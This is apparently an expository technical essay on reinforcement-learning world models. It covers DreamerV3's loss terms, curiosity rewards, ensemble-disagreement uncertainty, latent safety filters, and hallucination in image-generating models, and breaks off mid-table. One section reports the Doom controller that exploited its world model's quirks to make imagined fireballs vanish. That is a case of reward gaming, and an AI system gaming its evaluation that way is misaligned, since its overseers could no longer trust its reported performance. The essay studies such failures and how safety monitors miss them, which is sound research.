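Average surprise falls as training goes on. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) tracked average surprise while DreamerV2 trained in an unchanging grid world, and found that it settled and then declined steadily. But a low average can still hide rare events. For the drawer, the average at the optimum is only 0.008 nats per visit.

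### What the one-nat floor changes

The calculation so far leaves out the one-nat floor on the dynamics loss. On an ordinary visit the divergence is 0.001 nats, far below the floor, so the dynamics loss has no effect on the weights. The 999 ordinary visits therefore no longer lower $p$, while the visit with the missing key, at 6.9 nats, still raises it.

| Prior probability of "gone" | Cost when gone | Cost when there | Average without floor | Average with floor |
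|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 | 1.0000 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.0146 | 1.0036 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.0079 | 1.0059 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.0093 | 1.0082 |

Once the floor is added, predicting even odds gives a lower loss than predicting the true frequency. The loss is flat at its minimum for any $p$ between $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$, because in that range neither outcome's loss exceeds one nat.

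This holds only if nothing else in the frame is unpredictable. The floor applies to the total divergence at a step, so surprise from other sources counts towards it. If a cat's movements around the room alone contribute more than one nat at every visit, the floor has no effect, and the best $p$ is 0.001 again. Below one nat, the best $p$ falls smoothly as the steady contribution from other sources grows. It is 0.39 at 0.5 nats, 0.10 at 0.9 nats, and 0.01 at 0.99 nats. If the cat is there on only one ordinary visit in ten, and the other visits are fully predictable, the best $p$ is also about 0.01, ten times the true frequency.

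These figures are calculated from the published loss, so they depend on how the floor works in practice. The paper's formula applies it separately at each time step. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.categorical_kl_terms*, part of a reimplementation, confirms that the divergence is summed over all components before the floor applies, and describes this as matching the reference DreamerV3 code. Some implementations may instead apply the floor to each component, as another page of the PyTorch documentation describes. In that case, a wandering cat would make no difference unless it shared a component with the key.

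It is uncertain how far a real model would drift from the true frequency. Moving from 0.001 into the flat range lowers the average loss by just 0.006 nats per visit, and only the rare visits produce the updates that move the prediction there. The same network also computes the prior for every situation, so training on other drawers and rooms changes its prediction here. The drift would be easy to measure by having a trained model imagine opening the drawer many thousands of times, counting how often the key is missing, and repeating the test with a model trained without the floor.

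The floor also matters for events that never happen. In a fully predictable room, the prior could give a total probability of up to 0.63 to latents that the encoder never outputs, and the dynamics loss would be no higher than for a perfect prediction. Some of those latents may decode to the same output as the correct one. Training normally starts with a high divergence and brings it down only to about the floor, but the dynamics loss does not remove the probability that remains on those latents. The loss therefore allows imagined states that the environment would never produce, and it allows more of them in quiet environments than in busy ones.

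### The 1% mixture and the largest possible surprise

The other departure from plain log-loss is the 1% uniform mixture, which limits the surprise that any frame can cause.

With 32 components of 32 codes each, every code has a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. The divergence of one component is greatest when the prior is as certain as possible of one code and the encoder is as certain as possible of another:

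$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.9903}{0.0003125} \approx 8.0 \text{ nats}$$

The total for all 32 components can't exceed about 255 nats. *Mind Dreamer* uses this 32-by-32 latent for its baseline, but it isn't DreamerV3's default. Hafner and colleagues list 16 codes per component for their smallest model, 32 for the 50-million-parameter model, 64 for the 200-million-parameter default and 96 for the largest. If the default also has 32 components, its total can't exceed about 277 nats, given the earlier limit of 8.7 nats per component with 64 codes.

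As a result, surprise in a single component hardly distinguishes rare events from ones that have never occurred. An event with a prior probability of one in 1,000 produces 6.9 nats of surprise, and a code that has never come up in this situation produces at most 8.7. The prior also can't learn a frequency below one in 6,400 for a single code, however much data it gets. With the 1% mixture, the best prior probability for the missing key is about 0.00115 instead of 0.001, a much smaller distortion than the floor can cause.

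The mixture has a bigger effect on imagination. Even when the network is certain about every component, each still has a 1% chance of taking a code at random. With 32 components, about 27% of imagined states would contain at least one code the network did not predict, and over 15 steps nearly every imagined trajectory would include one. These errors probably matter less than their frequency suggests, because the decoder and the memory train on encoder latents with the same random errors and can learn to tolerate a single odd code. An odd code would be harder to tolerate in a component that alone determines whether the key is there.

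### Averaged pictures and small keys

The random latent also lets the model represent a rare event as a whole event with a small probability. A network trained with squared error to predict the next image directly, with no random variable, can't do this.

Suppose the mug is equally likely to end up at the left or right end of a shelf, and its pixels have brightness 1 while the background has brightness 0. Each pixel where the mug might be is then 1 half of the time. Predicting 0.5 for that pixel gives the lowest average squared error, 0.25, whereas predicting 0 or 1 gives an average of 0.5. The best image therefore shows two half-transparent mugs, although the shelf only ever holds one solid mug. *World Models* attributes the blurry reconstructions of pixel-wise decoders to the assumption of Gaussian noise around each pixel, which leads to the same squared-error loss.

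Rare events disappear from the best average image. If the key is gone once in 1,000 visits, that image shows the key at 99.9% of its usual contrast. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.1% is about a quarter of one level.

In DreamerV3, the encoder receives the real frame during training and can put "left" or "right" into the latent, so the decoder has only one outcome to draw. In imagined rollouts, the model samples "left" or "right" from the prior, and the decoder draws one solid mug. For the key, the decoder draws a full drawer nearly every time and an empty one occasionally.

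This works only if the latent distinguishes the possible frames. When two different frames get the same latent and the same memory, the decoder again does best by drawing their average. Averaging rollouts can cause the same problem. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) evaluates DreamerV3 by running 500 random rollouts from the same starting state and averaging the predicted latent vectors at each step. When the rollouts diverge, the average may match none of them, so it helps that the paper also scores the single rollout closest to what happened. That score is optimistic, because nobody can pick the closest rollout without knowing the outcome.

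Whether the latent carries a distinction depends partly on how many pixels the distinction affects. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 12,288 numbers. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* describes the image loss as a sum over the whole frame, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the key covers four pixels and differs from the drawer by 0.5 in each colour, drawing a key that isn't there adds 12 × 0.5² = 3 to the loss. A 1.6% error in the brightness of every pixel adds about the same amount. Early in training, when the whole picture is inaccurate, the key makes up very little of the loss. The ball in the Atari game Pong is even smaller than the key.

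Encoding a rare event also raises the representation loss. At 6.9 nats of surprise, this loss is 0.69 higher when the encoder marks the key as missing than when it outputs the expected "there", assuming other surprise already exceeds the floor. With a contrast of 0.5, encoding the key's absence still lowers the total loss, because it avoids an image error of 3. With a contrast below about 0.24, the image error is less than 0.69, so the total loss at that step is lower if the encoder outputs "there" for an empty drawer. (The threshold is 0.34 if an implementation halves the squared error, as the paper's formula for vector inputs does.) The model may therefore never learn a probability for a faint, rare detail, because leaving it out of the encoding gives a lower loss.

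Hafner and colleagues chose the small weight of the representation loss partly for this reason. They note that games with simple graphics, where individual pixels matter, need weaker pressure towards predictable latents than complex scenes do. The reward head can also help the model encode a key if the key affects the reward soon after it appears. But when Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value signals or the image signal from shaping the latents, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the image signal.

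### Surprise as a reward, and the noise screen

Researchers have also added a reward for surprise to make agents seek out rare events, rather than learn only from those they happen to meet. In the simplest version, the reward is proportional to the model's prediction error, so the agent visits places its model can't yet predict, then moves on as the model learns them and the reward shrinks.

The standard objection to rewarding an agent for prediction error is that it can sit in front of a screen of random noise forever. If each pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random in every frame, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel however long the agent watches.

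Replacing prediction error with DreamerV3's Bayesian surprise wouldn't necessarily help. In the snow-screen paradox, the viewer's belief about whether there was a signal soon stopped changing. DreamerV3's latent state can also encode the pattern of dots, which is new in every frame. A component that used its 64 codes to record part of the pattern would add about four nats of surprise at each step. The representation loss discourages the encoder from recording noise, but the image loss encourages it.

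A better reward would distinguish noise from ignorance, which the prior's probabilities can't do. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) trains several small networks to predict the next latent features and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions differ, a measure called ensemble disagreement. For a noisy pixel, all the networks end up predicting 0.5, so the disagreement is zero and the agent gets no reward for watching the screen. Pressing an untried switch earns a reward only until the networks agree on the result, which takes a few presses. Plan2Explore also computes this reward on imagined trajectories, so the agent can seek out uncertain states it hasn't visited yet.

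Curiosity rewards are still in use. The agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) gets a reward for reducing its world model's epistemic uncertainty, and it set a record for learning from little experience among world-model agents that don't plan. It also had several other improvements, including a different way of choosing replay data, so the record can't be credited to curiosity alone.

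In a broader comparison, different exploration rewards did well in different environments. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, built 24 such rewards into DreamerV3, following Plan2Explore's basic method. The agents explored without any task reward, and the researchers then measured how well each agent performed tasks using its learned world model, before any practice directed at those tasks. On 25 control tasks, ensemble disagreement was among the best rewards, and many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, plain prediction error did especially well, but the best method reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Across the image-based tests with tasks that build on one another, the Never Give Up reward, which multiplies novelty within the current episode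 by novelty over the agent's lifetime, did best.

Keller and colleagues suggest that a simpler exploration reward can work when the environment is rich and the learned features are good. Their version of prediction error compares features computed from DreamerV3's memory, not raw pixels, so noise that the encoder leaves out can't attract the agent. Noise that gets into the latent could still attract it, because that noise enters the next memory and makes the features unpredictable. Craftax has many chance events but no screen of endless noise, so the success of prediction error there doesn't answer the old objection that an agent rewarded this way could get stuck watching noise. Adding such a screen to the same 24-way comparison would test the objection directly.

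## Imagined futures that begin in an unfamiliar state

An agent that trains inside a world model gets its rewards from the model's predictions. If a wrong prediction leads to a high reward, training pushes the policy towards it, a problem known as model exploitation. Predictions tend to be worst in states unlike the training data, so researchers try to detect when a rollout enters such states, most often by measuring disagreement within an ensemble of models. This works fairly well one step ahead, but over longer rollouts the error can grow while disagreement stays low or falls.

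### The controller that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that shares its title with the survey discussed earlier. They modelled a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

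Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary search to find the parameters that kept the player alive longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither is possible under the real game's rules, so the vanished fireball is an example of an unreachable state.

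Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks are easy to find. A controller trained to score highly can reach states far from the training data, where the model is often wrong. The controller also receives the recurrent network's hidden state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent in this case as optimising against a neural network's quirks.

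To fix this, they made the model more random. Its recurrent network outputs a mixture of several Gaussian distributions, so different Gaussians can represent different events, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model samples less likely outcomes. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 episodes of the real game.

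| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model, because the model had become harder than the game.

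At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need a clever exploit to avoid being hit. Suppose the network gives "shoot" a probability of 5% at some step. The usual way to apply a temperature $\tau$ is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale the results to add up to one. The probability of a shot then falls to 0.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and to less than one in a trillion at 0.1, but rises to about 7% at 1.15. A low temperature therefore removes the rare events that matter most, so the controller never has to learn to dodge.

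Randomness also makes the remaining exploits unreliable. To put out a fireball, the controller has to steer the model's hidden state quite precisely, and random sampling disturbs that state at every step. A policy that still scores well must work in many slightly different versions of the game, so it is more likely to work in the real one.

However, the imagined scores don't help in choosing the temperature. The setting with the highest imagined score, 0.10, had the lowest score in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find a good setting. The extra noise also affects every prediction, including the accurate ones, whereas a more targeted remedy would act only in situations the model hasn't learned to predict.

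### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Ensemble disagreement is one such remedy, and researchers first established it in models of physical state variables, such as positions, joint angles and speeds. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes two well-known methods. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the imagined reward, and MOReL ends a rollout with a penalty when it leaves the region the model has learned. Both rely on measured uncertainty rising when a rollout goes wrong.

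Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this also holds for RSSMs. In simulation, they trained agents to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move, with five training runs for each of the four tasks. They tested both the original RSSM, which has a Gaussian latent, and a version with DreamerV2's categorical latent but none of the other changes in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3.

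For each run, Berger and colleagues collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random start states. They measured ensemble disagreement using five additional networks that predicted the next latent state. From the rollouts, they took the 10 states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the 10 with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They then ran 10 new imagined rollouts from each state, with the trained policy choosing the actions. For comparison, they also ran rollouts in which a real observation corrected the latent state before each one-step prediction.

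The true error is hard to measure because a latent vector has no units. Berger and colleagues therefore trained an extra decoder, together with the world model, to read the body's position from the latent state. They ran each rollout's actions in the simulator and took the average absolute difference between the decoded and simulated positions as the error. Adding the decoder hardly changed the agents' performance.

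When real observations kept correcting the state, rollouts from familiar starts stayed accurate and rollouts from unfamiliar starts became more accurate. In imagination, without those corrections, the error grew in both. But disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar starts, and in rollouts from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

Disagreement can fall as the error grows. Suppose the state is a single number, the familiar region is centred on 0, and disagreement is proportional to the imagined state's distance from 0. The real state starts at 1 and grows by 5% a step, reaching 1.63 after 10 steps. If the model shrinks the state by 20% a step instead, the imagined state falls to 0.11. The error is then 1.52, but disagreement has fallen by 89%. If another model grows the state by 20% a step, the imagined state reaches 6.19. Its error is larger, at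 4.56, but disagreement has risen sixfold, so a simple threshold on disagreement would detect the error.

In the shrinking case, low disagreement correctly reflects that the ensemble predicts well what follows a familiar state, but the agent isn't in that state. Berger and colleagues call the pull towards familiar regions an attractor.

Some of the fall in disagreement might come from how the unfamiliar states were chosen. They had the most extreme values in a large collection, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The familiar starts are better evidence because they had the lowest values, so disagreement should, if anything, have risen afterwards. Instead, it stayed low while the error in body position grew.

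The predicted rewards were also systematically too high in imagination, although they were accurate with regular observations. Berger and colleagues found this by comparing the predictions with the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions, using all 1,000 start states. The proposed explanation is that a trained agent's experience consists largely of good performance, so a rollout that drifts towards familiar states also drifts towards high rewards.

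Ordinary model exploitation could produce the same result, since Dreamer trains its policy to get high rewards in imagination. Repeating the comparison with actions from a policy that never trained inside the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

The direct evidence for an attractor is qualitative. For each task, Berger and colleagues took the best training run, projected its latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing how the model moves them. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states bent towards the main flow of the arrows. But rollouts that converge in two dimensions may still be far apart in the full latent space. Berger and colleagues call these findings observations rather than definitive results.

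For contrast, Berger and colleagues plotted an ensemble model of physical state variables in a similar running task. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and the disagreement among its members stayed high. The two models also differed in training method and task version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of state. Berger and colleagues hypothesize that the attractor comes from the way a model learns a compressed latent space. If so, a better uncertainty estimate wouldn't remove it.

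Disagreement can also become uninformative without an attractor. Khan and Šiljak studied DINO-WM, a feature-predicting model, in a task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position fell from 0.56 at the first imagined step to 0.22 at the fifteenth. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, so the attractor did not appear. It still distinguished long rollouts from short ones, but it was a poor guide to which of two equally long rollouts was less accurate. The three ensemble members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, which probably affects the size of the disagreement, though Khan and Šiljak also found the main weakness in the original model.

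Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, also found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. In one test, which Khan and Šiljak describe, five predictors shared a frozen image encoder. The correlation between their disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.68 on data from a policy performing the task, but 0.03 on data from random behaviour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

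A model can predict rewards accurately while predicting the dynamics poorly, so checking its reward predictions isn't a safe substitute for checking its dynamics. Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task. The models that predicted the movement worse tended to earn lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90, but their reward-prediction errors were all small and nearly equal. The comparison covers only five related models on one task, so it can't establish a general rule.

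### An obstacle that fades during planning

A driving study shows that obstacles may get lost in a rollout. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained an RSSM on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. At each step, a planner rolled out hundreds of action sequences, each 12 to 15 steps long, and looked for the best one. The planner scored states sampled from the prior, so it could avoid an obstacle only if those states still represented the obstacle.

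Kwon and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small network that reads one fact from the latent state. They trained it on posterior states to detect whether an obstacle was ahead, then applied it without retraining to imagined states from 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without.

The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random obstacle sequence above a random clear one (chance is 0.5). The separation is the difference between the probe's average outputs for the two groups.

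| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| 1 imagined step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| 5 imagined steps | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| 10 imagined steps | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| 15 imagined steps | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The separation fell by 57%, and nearly half of that fall came in the first step. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the transition network loses information about the obstacle even though the encoder had captured it. But the probe was trained only on posterior states, so it may be less accurate on imagined ones. They argue that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step rather than a steady decline. This rules out a fixed mismatch, but not one that grows as the rollout drifts away from the posterior states. Training a probe on imagined states would settle the question, and they propose this as the next test.

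Kwon and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors could distinguish obstacle sequences from clear ones. It did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after 15. The test is slightly odd because disagreement is supposed to detect ignorance, and a model can be quite certain about an obstacle. Still, it shows that the predictors disagreed about as much in rollouts where an obstacle was fading as in rollouts without one. An attractor could explain this if clear roads dominated the training data, but Kwon and colleagues did not test for one.

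The car's behaviour is weaker evidence. When the software gave the planner the obstacles' coordinates, the car avoided all 28. Without this help, it avoided none of the nine obstacles on the route in that comparison. But Kwon and colleagues removed six aids at once, including the planner's explicit penalty for obstacles and its emergency steering, so lost information may not be the only reason for the collisions. The study also used a single training run and did not test DreamerV3.

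### What this means for latent safety filters

A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces any that would lead to a failure. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter inside a world model to prevent failures that are hard to define by hand, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

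A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns from labelled images to give a negative value to latent states that show a failure. The filter then learns a safety value for each state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state that the model predicts after action $a$. The value is the lowest classifier output along the best future the robot can still achieve. If the value is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. When an action would bring the value down to a small threshold, the filter replaces that action with the safest one it has found.

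The filter learns these values from imagined rollouts, so it inherits the model's mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would guarantee safety only relative to the training data. In their simulated driving task, they limited rollouts to 25 steps so that they wouldn't drift too far.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) added ensemble disagreement to this design and called the result UNISafe. They motivated the addition with an example in which a simulated car had to avoid a region that no trajectory in the training data entered. In the model's rollout of the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this rollout would treat driving into the region as safe.

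This looks like the attractor that Berger and colleagues later described, and Seo and colleagues drew a useful lesson from it. Judging only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss the error, because the car does arrive in a familiar place. UNISafe instead measures disagreement about the transition, using the state and action before the jump. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter counts that step as a failure:

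$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. In the car task, when the forbidden region was absent from training, this method classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. A method that used only the familiarity of the predicted latent reached 0.77.

The formula for $V$ partly protects UNISafe against falling disagreement. It takes the minimum along the whole future, so one uncertain step makes the value negative even if every later step looks safe. For example, if the outputs along a rollout are 1, −1, 1 and 1, the minimum is −1, whereas the average is 0.5. The filter therefore still penalises the jump even after the imagined car has reached familiar states.

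Rollouts from familiar starts are a more serious problem. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, errors in these rollouts built up while disagreement stayed low, so the filter might have no single step to penalise. UNISafe learns its values from rollouts of up to 20 steps in the car task and 30 in the robot tasks, which is long enough for errors to accumulate. A low score at every step therefore doesn't show that the whole rollout is right. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the filter classifies the transition as familiar.

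Seo and colleagues' practical results still support UNISafe, because they measured failures in the simulator or on a real robot rather than in the model's imagination. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 episodes without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with UNISafe, although episodes that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. On a real robot playing Jenga, they replayed 50 action sequences that had previously made the tower collapse. With the earlier filter, 82% still failed, compared with 8% with UNISafe.

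This may be partly because UNISafe also checks the proposed action while the robot is running. The check starts from a state that includes the latest camera image and predicts only one step ahead, where disagreement is most informative. An extended version of the filter stops the robot if even the safest known action has high disagreement.

UNISafe's statistical guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses dangerous situations that are unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using held-out trajectories similar to the training data. In two of their three tasks, they chose it so that a new trajectory of this kind has a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps below the threshold.

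Disagreement can stay low when a scene looks familiar but its physics has changed. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Khan and Šiljak tested a slippery floor in the block-pushing task. The error in the block's position nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by 23%, whereas a harmless change in the lighting raised it by 13%.

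Seo and colleagues assumed that no unknown disturbances would occur, so these tests go beyond what they claimed. They did test a harder version of the block task with varied sizes, weights and friction, in which UNISafe cut failures from 52% to 22%. But that version mixed changes the camera can detect, such as size, with changes it can't, such as friction, so the result doesn't show whether the filter handles the undetectable ones.

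Disagreement also can't restore information missing from the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. In the driving study, an obstacle seemed to fade partly from an imagined state. If an obstacle faded completely, the filter would have no basis for rejecting the plan.

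Cao and Bansal propose measuring the model's prediction errors instead. After each step, their filter calculates the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder inferred from the new image. It uses recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction, then scores the proposed action by the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose as soon as the car entered, and the filter steered the car away in time.

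This signal arrives only after the robot has acted, too late to prevent the first step into danger. Like Bayesian surprise, it can stay small if the encoder represents a strange image as an expected one. It also measures errors one step at a time, so small errors that add up over a long plan may never make the radius large enough to change the filter's decision.

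## Image-generating world models that redraw an unseen maze as a familiar one

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder that can represent a strange image as an expected one. Given a maze absent from its training data, the encoder may put the agent and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a training maze. The world model then predicts what will happen in the wrong maze.

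Their model generates images, and such models differ from DreamerV3 in how much of the past they keep and in what happens when a real frame contradicts the prediction.

### Drawing the next frame from noise

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained DIAMOND, an early image-generating world model, on Atari games. They added random noise to real frames, and a network learned to recover each clean frame from the noisy one, the four frames before it and the agent's actions. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in three steps. The new frame then replaces the oldest frame in the input for the next prediction.

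The number of steps matters when the future is uncertain. Training minimises squared error, so the best single guess from pure noise is the average of the possible frames, like the two half-transparent mugs on the shelf. In the game Boxing, a one-step version drew the opponent blurry because its moves were unpredictable, but drew the player sharply because the network received the player's actions. With several steps, both boxers were sharp, because each step moves the picture closer to one particular outcome.

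Four frames cover less than a third of a second of play. Suppose DIAMOND simulates the house with the key in the drawer. Once the agent has looked away for four frames, the network's input no longer shows any trace of the key. When the agent opens the drawer again, the network can only draw a key about as often as keys appeared in similar scenes during training. The policy has its own recurrent memory, which may still contain information about the key and then conflict with a frame the world model generated without that information.

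Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger version on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike. When a player walked up to a wall or lost sight of the scene, the model sometimes generated a different weapon or another part of the map. It was more likely to drift in areas that players rarely visited. The model also let players jump again in mid-air, although the real game ignores a second jump. Players had seldom tried this in the training data, so the model applied the effect of an ordinary jump and produced a state that the game cannot reach. Alonso and colleagues expect more data and larger models to fix many of these errors, but not the model's lack of memory.

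### The Dreamer 4 design

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) build Dreamer 4 from two networks. They first train a tokenizer, whose encoder compresses each frame into a code and whose decoder turns the code back into a picture. During training they hide up to 90% of each image, so the tokenizer also learns to fill in missing parts. They then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions.

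The transformer generates codes by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a real code $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the real code. The network learns to estimate the real code from the mixture. To generate a new code, it starts from noise and takes four steps, each towards its latest estimate.

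Suppose that one number in the code gives the position of the mug, with −1 for the left end of the shelf and +1 for the right, and that both ends are equally likely. Let the noise start at 0.8. At first, the best estimate is the average, 0, so the number moves a quarter of the way there, to 0.6. A value of 0.6 at this stage is slightly more likely if the mug is on the right, so the next estimate is 0.26, followed by 0.75 and 1.00. The final value is 1. If the noise starts at −0.8 instead, the final value is −1. The mug always ends up at one end of the shelf, and the starting noise determines which. (Dreamer 4 also trains its network to land accurately after large steps, so its intermediate estimates would differ somewhat.)

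Dreamer 4's transformer has a window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of Minecraft. A human player attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as digging a pit or looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model with a window of 1.6 seconds. After the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon added large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4 avoided this, but items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. Hafner and colleagues name short memory as one of Dreamer 4's main weaknesses.

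### A real frame without a prior

Neither DIAMOND nor Dreamer 4 has a prior and posterior like DreamerV3's, so neither provides a Bayesian surprise. When DIAMOND plays the real game, its policy reads the frames directly and doesn't use the world model. In Dreamer 4, the tokenizer encodes the real frame without using the transformer's prediction, so the code added to the context window doesn't revise an earlier belief about that frame.

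An engineer could measure surprise by generating a frame and comparing it with the real one. But the generated frame is only one sample. It may differ from the real frame only because it shows the mug at the other end of the shelf, even though the model assigned both positions the same probability. Comparing the real frame with many samples would help, but it would take more computation.

Memory and evidence can still conflict in Dreamer 4. If the agent saw the key in a drawer five seconds ago and the drawer is now empty, the window contains codes for both views, and the transformer's weights determine how much each affects the prediction. The older view drops out of the window after 9.6 seconds, even if it is still relevant, whereas in DreamerV3 the gates determine how quickly the old memory fades.

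Dreamer 4's policy takes the transformer's output as its input, so it depends on the tokenizer even in the real environment. If the tokenizer encodes the wrong scene, the policy acts on that scene.

### Three kinds of hallucination

To find out where such models fail, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms and mazes to Atari games. It includes the true actions and rewards, and a working simulator for every task, so researchers can check any prediction against what would have happened. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks, using sequences of 24 frames (1.6 seconds of video), and kept the other ten tasks for testing.

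Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination by the stage at which they arise. The redrawn maze is a perceptual hallucination, which comes from the tokenizer alone. The tokenizer compresses each frame's 150,528 colour values into 4,096 numbers, and it learned to do this only for scenes in its training data. When it receives an unfamiliar layout, it can produce the numbers for the nearest familiar one.

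The surprising observation is therefore lost before the transformer makes any prediction. Suppose the real maze has a wall across a corridor that was open in the training maze. The transformer receives a code for the open corridor and predicts that the agent can walk through, which would be correct in the training maze. If the tokenizer makes the same mistake on the next frame, the new code will match the prediction about the corridor. Comparing the two then won't reveal the wall, and the first evidence of it may be that the agent fails to move forward.

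The encoded scene is normally coherent because the training maze was a possible maze. But it combines the agent's position in the real maze with the walls of the training maze. If the agent stands in a real corridor that was solid wall in the training maze, the scene shows the agent inside a wall, which is a contradictory state.

In an action-ignoring hallucination, the transformer predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on what the agent does. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among the sequences in a batch, and they count the actions as ignored if the prediction error rises by less than 10%. Such a model is of little use for planning, because every plan leads to nearly the same predicted future.

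The third kind, scene-diverging hallucination, develops over a rollout. In the paper's example, a Pong ball teleports back into play when somebody scores, putting the game in an unreachable state. The paper counts a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than a still copy of the last real frame.

### Reconstruction before and after fine-tuning

The size of the perceptual failure is easiest to see without any prediction, by encoding a real frame and decoding it again. Hansen and Wang measure the result in decibels of PSNR, a standard measure of image accuracy. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

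$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

Their tokenizer reached 38.3 dB on ten training tasks, a root-mean-square pixel error of about 1.2% of the brightness range, but only 17.3 dB on the ten unseen tasks, an error of about 13.6%. They also tested four off-the-shelf tokenizers trained on much larger image or video collections.

| Tokenizer | Training tasks (dB) | Unseen tasks (dB) |
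|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's, before fine-tuning | 38.3 | 17.3 |
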